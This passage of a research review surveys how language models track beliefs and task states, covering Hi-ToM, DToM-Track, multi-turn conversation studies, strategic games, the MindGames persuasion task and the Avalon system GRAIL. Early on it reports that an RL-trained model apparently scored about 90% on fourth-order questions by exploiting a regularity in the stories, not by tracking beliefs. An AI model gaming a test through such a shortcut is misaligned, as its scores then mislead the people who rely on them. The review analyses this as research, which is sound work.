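Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM questions of the first three orders. Oddly, its accuracy then rose with depth, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which were not in its training data. When they trained it only on fourth-order questions, its first-order accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. They conclude that the model had exploited some regularity in the stories, but they don't identify it.

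The way Hi-ToM generates its stories suggests a shortcut that models could be using. In a chapter without false statements, the answer to a nested question is the object's location when the first of the people named in the question left. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so 80% of the time they include the first person to leave. In the other 20%, the answer is the object's location when the second person left, which is the same place if that person didn't move it. Hi-ToM's script decides at random whether each person moves the object. If the chance is one half, a model that ignores the names and always gives the object's location when the first person left will be right about 80 + 10 = 90% of the time.

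The same calculation for shallower questions gives lower figures, because the first person to leave is less likely to be in the question. The table compares this rule with Sarangi and Salam's results, in percent.

| Order of question | Expected from the rule | Model trained only on fourth-order questions | Untrained model with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 35.0 | 65.8 |
| Second | 61 | 52.5 | 48.3 |
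| Third | 78 | 73.3 | 29.2 |
| Fourth | 90 | 85.8 | 34.2 |

The trained model's accuracy closely follows the rule's curve. This doesn't prove that the model uses the rule, and the calculation leaves out stories with several chapters or false statements. But the calculation shows how a model could score about 90% on fourth-order questions without tracking anyone's beliefs. In these stories, the answers become easier to guess as depth increases, even though the number of possible nested beliefs grows quickly, as the theory section explained.

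### Little transfer to different tests

If training taught a general skill, that skill should carry over to other tests. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes transfer to deeper questions, to unfamiliar settings and to other question sets. On Hi-ToM, success on deeper questions is weak evidence of a general skill because of the shortcut described above, so the other two kinds of transfer matter more.

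Lu and colleagues did find some transfer to other questions. Reinforcement learning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on ToMi from 47.8% to 80.2%, although ToMi was not in the training data. But ToMi's stories follow a similar template, in which people enter rooms and move objects between containers. Training on answers alone did about as well, at 79.6%.

Sarangi and Salam used tests that differed more from the training data. They trained seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B on different combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, then tested them on OpenToM, which was not in any version's training data. With chain-of-thought prompting, the original model scored 59.2%, and the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training sometimes made the model worse. Its score on FANToM's two-choice belief questions fell from 27.0% to 14.5% after training only on ExploreToM.

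The skill didn't even carry over to a different type of question about the same kind of conversation. Training on FANToM's two-choice questions raised accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%. On questions that require listing everyone who knows something, the same model scored 40.9%, down slightly from 43.0% before training. A model that had learned to track who was present in the conversation should have improved on both.

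All of these models are small by current standards, and the researchers used at most a few thousand training questions. Larger models with more varied training might do better. The experiments still show that a model's high score on the test its developer trained it for is poor evidence that it tracks beliefs, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

### Recent models

Newer models already do so well on simple stories that longer reasoning can improve little. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 estimated how likely a character with a false belief was to look in each of several containers. It gave almost 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high.

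Bawatneh and colleagues gave models a harder task, writing out and labelling everyone's beliefs, but extra thinking made little difference either. On 21 stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.3 at extracting beliefs with thinking off and 64.6 with it on. GPT-5 labelled beliefs with 92.0% accuracy at low effort and 92.5% at medium. These differences are too small to mean much with so few stories.

Hi-ToM remains hard for small models. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues reported that, with a plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.4%, Qwen-2.5-7B 40.7% and GPT-oss-20B 32.6%. The best prompt without solved examples added only two to six points. Solved examples raised the Llama and Qwen scores to about 60%, but the examples may have revealed facts about the story, as with *OpenToM*.

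Larger models also struggle with a newer test of nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (September 2026) tested four models on 1,800 questions using chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. HOPTRACE, a more structured method, raised all four scores to between 70% and 73%. These runs did not request extended thinking, so the models could improve just by organising their steps differently.

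## Long interactions and changing beliefs

Sally's story can get longer in several ways. A model might read one long text in which Sally leaves early and two hundred unimportant events follow. Sally might come back, see the marble in the box, leave again and miss another move, so that her belief is corrected and then becomes false again. Or a user might reveal the events one message at a time and ask after each one where Sally will look. The model then reads its own earlier answers, right or wrong, along with each new message.

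In a long text, the model has to find the few events that matter. When a belief changes, it has to keep the old and new versions apart, and in an interaction it also has to avoid building on its own mistakes. FANToM provides some evidence about long texts, since written steps made GPT-4 less sensitive to length, but even its full conversations are short. The evidence for the other two situations is less direct. The studies of changing beliefs below didn't compare results with and without reasoning, and the studies of long interactions that did were about the state of a task rather than anyone's beliefs.

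### Recalling a belief after it has changed

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, built a test called DToM-Track from conversations in which somebody changes their mind. In one example, Alex wants to book a table at Bella's Bistro for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows that it requires 24 hours' notice. Alex learns this at turn 4. The researchers can then ask about the belief before the change, the belief after it, and the change itself:

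| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before turn 3, what did Alex believe about reservations? | The restaurant accepts same-day bookings |
| After turn 4, what does Alex believe about reservations? | The restaurant requires 24 hours' notice |
| At which turn did Alex's belief change? | Turn 3–4 |

The conversations follow a ten-turn plan. Llama-3-70B played both characters, and before each line of speech it wrote a private thought, such as "I believe that…", that the other character couldn't see. The researchers scheduled each change for turn 4 or later and told the character to signal it with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized". The resulting dataset has 5,794 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. Of these, 340 are about the state before a change and 527 are about the state after it.

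The table shows the accuracy of six models, most of them from 2024, on four of the question types. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Before the change | After the change | When it changed | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.9 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Large | 40.0 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
| Ministral-14B | 30.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 45.9 |
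| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 57.9 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Average | 27.7 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 44.7 |

The models weren't all guessing about earlier beliefs, even though their average score was close to chance. Llama-3.1-8B got about 41 of the 340 questions right, when guessing would have got about 85, so it must have systematically preferred a wrong option. In the restaurant example, the wrong options for the first question include the 24-hour rule, so a model that always reported the current belief would get that question wrong and the second one right. This is a likely explanation for the low scores, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report which wrong options the models chose.

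The old beliefs may also have been harder to find in the conversation, because characters signalled a change aloud but may never have voiced what they believed before it. The paper doesn't specify whether the tested models could read the characters' private thoughts. If they couldn't, some questions about the past required more inference than the matching questions about the present. Language models also checked the questions and answers, and without a human score, we don't know how many of the questions a careful reader could answer.

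All six models answered zero-shot, without written reasoning, so the study shows a weakness of the models but doesn't show that chain of thought fails. Written steps might well help, because a trace that adds a row for every event, like the table for Sally and Anne, still contains the old belief when the question comes. A summary that the model keeps rewriting may have lost it.

### How much of the past a question needs

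A question about someone's current belief can also require looking back at earlier states. *Zero, Finite, and Infinite Belief History of Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Tang and Belle, 2024) classifies questions by how much history they need. With zero belief history, the model can find the person's latest belief directly in the available information. With a finite history, it has to reason from a limited record of earlier states. With an infinite history, no list of states could be complete, so the model needs a rule for what the person would believe in any situation.

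In the game used to test zero and finite histories, the model manages a warehouse. Five users leave items in a locker, and the game keeps shuffling the items. Users sometimes visit a room, possibly several times, where a live monitor updates their beliefs. When a user comes to collect an item, the model must name the position where that user believes it is. In the finite version, some users instead see an old snapshot of the locker, and the model learns only how far back it was taken.

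Suppose an item has been in positions 2, 4, 1 and 5, in that order. A user who has just looked at the live monitor believes it is in position 5. A user who has just seen the third-to-last state believes it is in position 4, which the model has to work out by counting back through the record.

Six models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 32.06 on the zero-history version and 26.33 on the finite-history version, and every model did worse on the finite-history version. Some of the drop may come from difficulty with counting rather than with tracking beliefs. Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, had the best score on both versions, ahead of models ten times its size. Tang and Belle report no comparison with and without written reasoning, and leave infinite histories to future work.

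### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

In an interaction, the model also has to deal with what it has already written. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split tasks such as coding and maths problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and reveals only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The model has to track the user's requirements, but not what the user or anyone else believes.

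Across 15 models and six tasks, performance fell by an average of 39% when the models received a task in pieces rather than all at once. The table shows how two OpenAI models from 2024 scored on average across four of the tasks when the pieces were presented in different ways.

| How the user presents the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
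| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then everything again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The models did nearly as well with the list as with the original wording, so splitting up the task didn't lose much information. A conversation with just two pieces was enough to make both models unreliable. Neither model got worse on a translation task where each turn only added two more sentences. The researchers suspect that the problem arises when new information changes the whole answer. This can happen in a belief story, where a late remark that Sally peeked through the window changes where she will look.

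Laban and colleagues conclude that additional reasoning alone does not solve the problem. The two models they tested as reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their single-turn performance, and the average for all 15 models was 61%. The researchers did not run either model with its reasoning switched off, so their results do not show whether the models would have done even worse without it.

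Newer models have the same problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. Again, neither model was run both with and without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues blame unclear requests rather than forgetting. A tool that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. When another model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using guidelines learned from earlier failures, the score rose to 73.9%. They argue that reasoning can't supply information the user hasn't given. That is true early in a conversation, but by the end the user has normally given all of it. The model then has to combine the pieces and drop any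 earlier guesses that conflict with them, and reasoning could help with that.

Thinking seems to help models understand long dialogues. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026), a test of this ability, switching thinking on improved the scores of all five model families that have such a switch by 7.1 to 14.0 percentage points. The gain was smallest on questions that test whether a model can hold back from acting too early. This may help explain the results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, because answering too early is one of the main faults that Laban and colleagues identified. However, an overall gain doesn't show whether thinking helps more or less as a dialogue grows.

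### Following a known rule for many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, varied both reasoning and length. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total. The model always has the rule and the information it needs, so it can fail only in carrying out the steps. The total is a task state, like an object's position, and nobody has a false belief about it.

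With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with a constant reliability of 99% per turn, the figure assumed in the theory section, that chance would fall below 50% only after 69 turns. Errors accumulated faster than they would at a constant rate because the models' accuracy on each new turn fell as the conversation went on.

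Models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns when they didn't have to keep a running total. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. Looking up the numbers while also keeping the total was harder still.

Written reasoning made a large difference. At two words per turn, every model failed without it, while Qwen3 models with thinking on and Gemma 3 models with a chain-of-thought prompt could do the task. At ten words per turn, accuracy declined again even with reasoning, though larger models stayed accurate for more turns. The researchers also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not process even four without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, processed more than 100. GPT-5 did best with 2,176, followed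 by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432.

These results seem to conflict with those of Laban and colleagues because the tasks differ. In the running total, every message is complete, and reasoning helps the model apply a rule it already has. In the snowball problem, the first messages are incomplete, and a model that reasons about them at length may only produce a more elaborate guess. Replies from o3 and R1 were on average 33% longer than those from the other models, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. Tracking Sally's belief is like the running total when the story states who saw what, but more like the snowball problem when the model has to guess whether she noticed something.

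Reasoning can also fail to help with real tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of agents (models that use tools and take actions), describes a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved success. The study gives two explanations, neither specific to beliefs: agents can use only a limited amount of accumulated text, and they have difficulty recognising which of their attempts worked.

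### What perfect state tracking would add

One way to measure how much poor state tracking hurts a model is to have a program track the state for it and see how much the model improves. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LUMINA* with Qwen3 models in three simple games. At each turn, the program could report the exact current state, suggest the next step of an optimal plan, or replace the history with a short summary of the state.

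In ListWorld, the agent deletes unwanted items from a list, and every deletion changes the positions of the items after it. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a number and has to remember which branches it hasn't explored. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

Perfect state tracking helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent often has to return to an earlier branch, and made little difference in GridWorld. It also helped larger models more than smaller ones, once the researchers gave the larger models harder games to even out the starting scores. A good record of the state is therefore most useful when the next step depends on something the agent learned much earlier. Tracking a belief that someone formed before a long absence also depends on much earlier information.

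In all the main experiments, the models wrote out their reasoning before every action. Their gains from the reported state show that this reasoning had left some tracking errors, but they don't measure how many it had prevented. The researchers also tried Qwen3's thinking mode in early trials and found that token limits lowered performance. Token limits may also have lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance on Hi-ToM.

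Small tracking errors had large effects. In some of the longest games, the models almost never succeeded, even though more than 60% of their moves were optimal. Errors were especially harmful in ListWorld because an agent can't undo a wrong deletion. They usually matter less in belief tracking, since some mistakes never affect the answer.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested task states, not other people's beliefs. TreeWorld comes closest, because the agent has to keep track of what it knows itself. (Systems that maintain such a record for several people belong to "Keeping a separate record of beliefs".)

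### Recent information displaces older information

Nguyen and colleagues attribute their results to recency bias, in which the latest information has too much influence, and to interference, in which the new belief makes the old one harder to retrieve. The 36-point gap between current and earlier beliefs fits both explanations. The conversations have only about ten turns, so the models are very unlikely to have run out of room for the old belief. The paper doesn't break down the results by the number of turns since the change, which would help separate the two explanations because recency should matter more as the change gets older.

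Newer models fail in similar ways in real conversations. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares models' guesses about users' thoughts with the users' actual thoughts. In one case, GPT-5.4 took a user's "it" to mean some switches that the assistant had just explained, but the user was worried about licensing more generally. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a newly raised problem as a separate question and missed its role in the problem the user was already trying to solve. These examples concern people's actual reasons, so they are closer to theory of mind than the task studies are. But the researchers chose them to illustrate failures, so the examples can't show how often models make this mistake.

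Recency doesn't fully explain what models neglect. Laban and colleagues asked models to update a summary as a user introduced new documents over eight turns. In the final summaries, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn and 8% to those from turns 2 and 3, but the models also favoured documents from the first turn. If belief tracking works the same way, models could be more likely to neglect a belief someone forms mid-conversation than one they held at the start. None of these experiments tested whether written reasoning reduces the effect.

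### Early errors feed later ones

The evidence is stronger that models build on their own mistakes. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces of a task in one list, but 76.6% when it received them one at a time and then all together in a final message. It had the complete task both times, but in the second case the conversation also contained its own earlier attempts.

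Models also scored lower when they attempted a solution early. On coding and maths, they averaged 30.9% when they first proposed a solution in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the final fifth. Their solutions also grew longer with each attempt, as if they were adding to old answers instead of starting again. The link between timing and score may not be causal, because some problems may both prompt an early answer and be harder to solve.

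Sinha and colleagues tested the cause directly by replacing a model's earlier totals in the conversation with artificial ones. They varied how many were wrong and measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. More errors in the history led to more new errors, even though the model only had to add the next number to its last total. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone didn't explain their mistakes, but they too made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

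Qwen3 models with thinking on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma 3 models with a chain-of-thought prompt still made more errors when their history contained more errors. This is the clearest sign in these studies that reasoning training might protect a model from its earlier errors in a way that a prompt doesn't. But the two results come from different model families, and only the prompted models' histories included their earlier reasoning.

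The effect may be common outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failed agents and judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general research questions. They warn that these judgements are subjective.

None of these studies planted false answers about a person's beliefs. A direct test would be to tell a model that it had earlier answered "Sally will look in the box", continue the story with events Sally doesn't see, and check whether the error persists with thinking on and off.

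### Traces that disappear between turns

In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a thinking model's reasoning trace was removed after each turn, and only its answer stayed in the conversation. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain why thinking models did not repeat their errors, since a model without access to its earlier reasoning has to work through each turn afresh. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct result rather than continue the pattern in the conversation. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

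Deleting old reasoning traces from the conversation did not work for models that reason only because of a prompt. These models copied the format of the bare answers that remained and soon stopped reasoning. Keeping the traces avoided this but filled up the context window. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checks took up more of the context window and contained errors of their own.

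Deleting more of the history can help, depending on the task. Models without thinking kept the running total for longer when they could see only the last few turns. In LUMINA, replacing the history with a summary helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models but not the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones, which sometimes did worse. According to *Hy-MultiTurn*, removing the assistant's messages reduced its errors about the current state in one type of dialogue, but in another, those messages helped it remember requirements that were easy to overlook.

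Deleting old reasoning traces may hurt belief tracking more than it hurts keeping a running total. The latest total is all the model needs for the next step, but "Alex thinks the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice" doesn't include what Alex thought before. If the model worked out that earlier belief in a deleted trace, it has to infer it again from the conversation and may get it wrong. Testing the same reasoning model on DToM-Track with and without its old traces would show how much this matters.

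## Agents that must act on what others believe

The tests described so far measure whether a model can identify what someone believes. A model that plays a game, negotiates or works in a team also has to decide what to do, and identifying a belief correctly is useful only if the model's decision depends on it.

Game theory calls the right decision a best response. Suppose a model gives each possible move *o* of its opponent a probability *b*(*o*), and playing *a* against *o* pays *u*(*a*, *o*). The best response is the move *a* with the highest expected payoff,

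Σ *b*(*o*) × *u*(*a*, *o*),

where the sum runs over the opponent's moves. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay one point and a loss cost one. Against an opponent who plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, paper is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points, rock 0 and scissors −0.4.

An agent can choose the best response to its prediction and still fail if the prediction is wrong. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), each agent assumes its partner reasons one level less deeply than it does. If two people at a doorway both assume the other will walk on, both stop and wait.

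### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move, and also asked the models to predict that move. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind.

The table shows how many points per round each player lost compared with perfect play, and how many it would have lost if it had played the best response to its own predictions. Random play loses one point per round on average. The language models date from 2023.

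| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost | Points lost if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B predicted almost every move but played hardly better than at random. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls this the knowing-doing gap. However, it isn't clear how much the models knew, because language models are very good at continuing a list of identical moves. When the researchers phrased the prediction as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%.

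Riemer and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in this game and two others. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The table shows points lost per round against partners that never change their move. The games have different payoffs, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

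| Model and game | Answer only | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, rock-paper-scissors | 0.88 | 0.65 | – |
| Mixtral, Battle of the Sexes | 2.52 | 2.17 | – |
| Mixtral, Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.37 | 0.96 | – |
| Llama-3 70B, rock-paper-scissors | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3 70B, Battle of the Sexes | 1.39 | 2.48 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 70B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.77 |

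Going by the confidence intervals, written steps clearly helped in three rows and clearly hurt in one, and the other two differences are too small to interpret. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the weakest evidence here because betrayal scores highest against any partner that never changes its move. A model can therefore find the best move without predicting its partner's, and it may lose points just because it tends to cooperate.

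With chain of thought, Mixtral played rock-paper-scissors better even though its accuracy at predicting its partner's moves fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing, so the gain did not come from better predictions. Even when the researchers told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to play, it lost more points in all three games than the simple program, which had to learn the game from scratch.

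A model trained to reason did much better against unchanging partners. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, lost 0.07 points per round in rock-paper-scissors, slightly fewer than the simple program. Against a partner whose moves depended on the model's, it lost 0.91. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same change of partner raised its losses from 0.12 to 4.79, although in the Battle of the Sexes it did well against both. In rock-paper-scissors, it played better against the unchanging partner than its predictions would suggest. It correctly predicted only 63.7% of that partner's moves, and it would have lost 0.54 points per round by following those predictions. The researchers did not run the same model without its reasoning training, so they can't say how much of this was due to the training.

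### An extra step that infers intentions

In a more complicated game, a model may not work out what the other players intend unless its instructions require it. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, tested this with a six-player word game. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one truthful sentence, and then everyone votes to eliminate someone. The spy wins by surviving until two players are left.

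The researchers ran four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, as three kinds of player. The basic player goes straight from the descriptions to its own description or vote. The intention player first infers who the others are and whether it is itself the spy. The third kind also uses a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether the others' descriptions fit its own word.

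As spies, the basic players won 9.58% of their games, the intention players 13.75%, and those with the theorem prover 17.08%. If the other players had voted at random, the spy would have escaped about a third of the time, so they were usually good at finding it.

This design nearly isolates the reasoning method, because only the procedure changes and the models stay the same. But the tournament confounds the comparison, because each kind of spy faced teams of the other two kinds. The basic spies therefore always met better-equipped opponents, and the theorem-prover spies always met worse-equipped ones. The samples were also small, with 30 games for each model and pairing. The percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins out of 240, and a difference of ten wins could easily be chance. In a separate contest against a team that always used GPT-4o mini, the theorem-prover spies again won most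 often, between 13% and 33% of the time depending on the model.

### Recording beliefs as well as moves

Games show whether a model can use its beliefs while other players react to its moves, which questions like those in the Sally-Anne false-belief test can't show. But a loss alone doesn't show whether the model misjudged its opponent, judged correctly but chose badly, or was unlucky. Researchers have to record the model's beliefs during the game to tell these apart.

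In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games. In the simplest, the model repeatedly chooses between two moves against an opponent who picks at random with fixed odds. Just before each choice, the researchers used a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those odds from the language model's internal numbers. They also asked the language model directly what it believed.

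The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the models' stated beliefs. Playing the best response to those estimates would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. The models could also have played better by acting on their stated beliefs. So in this game, their main weakness was in turning beliefs into actions.

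When the researchers wrote the probe's estimates into the prompt, the models' moves changed a lot, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. This resembles what happened when Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 its partner's next move. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning would have helped them use the estimates to improve their payoffs.

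Another limit of the 95% figure is that a predictor using only the list of past moves estimated the odds nearly as well as the probe did. The probe may therefore have detected little more than a count of moves, which would be weak evidence that the model had formed a belief. The probe's result does show that the model had the information it needed.

The models' internal beliefs also deteriorated as games went on. The researchers compared each change in these beliefs with the change that probability theory prescribes. The correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-move game, and by the third turn in both a version of poker and a game about a hidden impostor.

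### Persuading a listener whose beliefs are hidden

In these games the model can only watch its opponent, but in a conversation it can also ask questions. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a persuasion task called MindGames in which asking is essential. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, each of which may affect three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the listener to choose one particular proposal. The listener doesn't know four of the effects and has its own preferences.

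In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the listener, who dislikes fast development and likes public trust, starts out preferring C. If the persuader says only that A will slow development and C will speed it up, the listener chooses A. If the persuader adds that B will slow development and increase public trust, the listener chooses B. In every game, the persuader can win by revealing two particular facts but loses by revealing all of them.

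The listener is a program that always picks the best proposal given what it knows. It answers questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully but never volunteers anything, and rhetoric has no effect on it. The persuader can see what the listener knows and likes in the "revealed" condition but has to ask in the "hidden" condition. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded. Its results for OpenAI's o3 come from a follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which reused the human results.

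| Persuader | Listener's mind hidden | Listener's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 124 people, about 200 games per condition | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 10% to 20% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The range for o1-preview reflects conflicting figures in the 2025 paper. The paper's statistical test found no clear difference between the model's result and 10%, a generous estimate of what a persuader would achieve by disclosing facts at random.

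Both reasoning models used a description of someone's mind far better than people did, but were worse at obtaining one. In the hidden condition, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the listener knew and liked in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. People's success rate rose from 20% by the third message to 29% by the eighth, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

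Variants of the task show that o1-preview could use the answers once it asked. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help. But the model won 60% of its games when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn. Each variant had only 20 games, but these differences are large. GPT-4o and two Llama models also asked more questions in these variants, but won no more often. They had trouble using the answers, which fits their scores of 20% or less in the revealed condition.

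The 2025 study used chain-of-thought prompts with every model, so it didn't test how they would do without step-by-step reasoning. The closest comparison is between ordinary and reasoning models. When the listener's mind was revealed, ordinary models scored at most 20%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored about 70% and o1-preview 78%. When it was hidden, all of them did about equally badly. Longer reasoning seems to have helped models work out the consequences of known beliefs, but not to have prompted them to find out unknown ones.

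The 2026 follow-up also replaced the program with people who played the listener's part, using assigned preferences. o3 succeeded in 51% of hidden games and human persuaders in 34%. With 43 and 44 games, that lead could be chance, but o3's improvement from 6% is too large to dismiss. Human listeners may have volunteered information or responded to rhetoric, so o3 could have persuaded them without tracking what they believed. Moore and colleagues also caution that o3's failure against the program may reflect poor planning or a mismatch with an uncooperative partner, rather than a poor understanding of minds.

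### Hidden roles in Avalon

If a model is poor at turning observations into beliefs, or beliefs into moves, a conventional program can take over those steps. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, using the game Avalon. Four Good players and two Evil ones vote on who should go on each quest. Any Evil player on a quest can secretly make it fail, and Evil wins after three failures. The main task is to work out who is Evil, which is simpler than tracking what each player believes.

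Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, got even a small case wrong, in which two of five players were Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob failed, and so did one by Carol and Dave. Each pair had to include an Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, had to be Good. A typical wrong answer gave every player a 50% chance of being Evil.

The researchers' system, GRAIL, divides the work as follows:

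1. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 past games, estimates from the parties, votes and quest results how likely each player is to be Evil.
2. A factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities to the rules connecting them, combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are Evil.
3. A language model reads the discussion and judges whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns this into a small adjustment, which grows as the game proceeds.
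4. A fixed rule proposes or approves a party only if every member is more likely Good than Evil. The language model writes the messages.

The table shows how often each kind of Good team won over 20 games per pairing. ReCon is an agent that reasons through several prompts each turn. Both ReCon and GRAIL used GPT-4.1.

| Good team | Against random play | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini | Average |
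|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 40% |

GRAIL's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is three games out of 80, so the two are effectively level. The difference in token use is much clearer, with GRAIL producing less than a tenth as many output tokens per round as any of the other three. The comparison with ReCon is the best controlled because both use the same language model, and the gap there is 32 points.

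The factor graph accounts for most of this. GRAIL still won 75% of games when it used the graph without input from the discussion, even with the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters). When it used the discussion without the graph, performance dropped sharply as the language model got smaller. Reading the discussion did make beliefs converge on the true roles by round three instead of round four or five.

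The researchers measured the accuracy of agents' beliefs by treating each vote against a party as a prediction that it contained an Evil player. GRAIL's votes were the most accurate, especially late in the game, while those of o4-mini and ReCon got worse in the fifth round. GRAIL's votes follow directly from its beliefs, but for the other agents, this measure can't distinguish a wrong belief from a failure to act on a correct one.

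GRAIL also played in teams with one person against two human Evil players. Its teams won 10 of 15 games, while teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (p = 0.054). The result is promising, but o4-mini was the weakest of the reasoning agents in the table. The researchers could not use DeepSeek-R1 because its responses were too slow and unreliable for live play.

### Giving werewolf players a list of suspects

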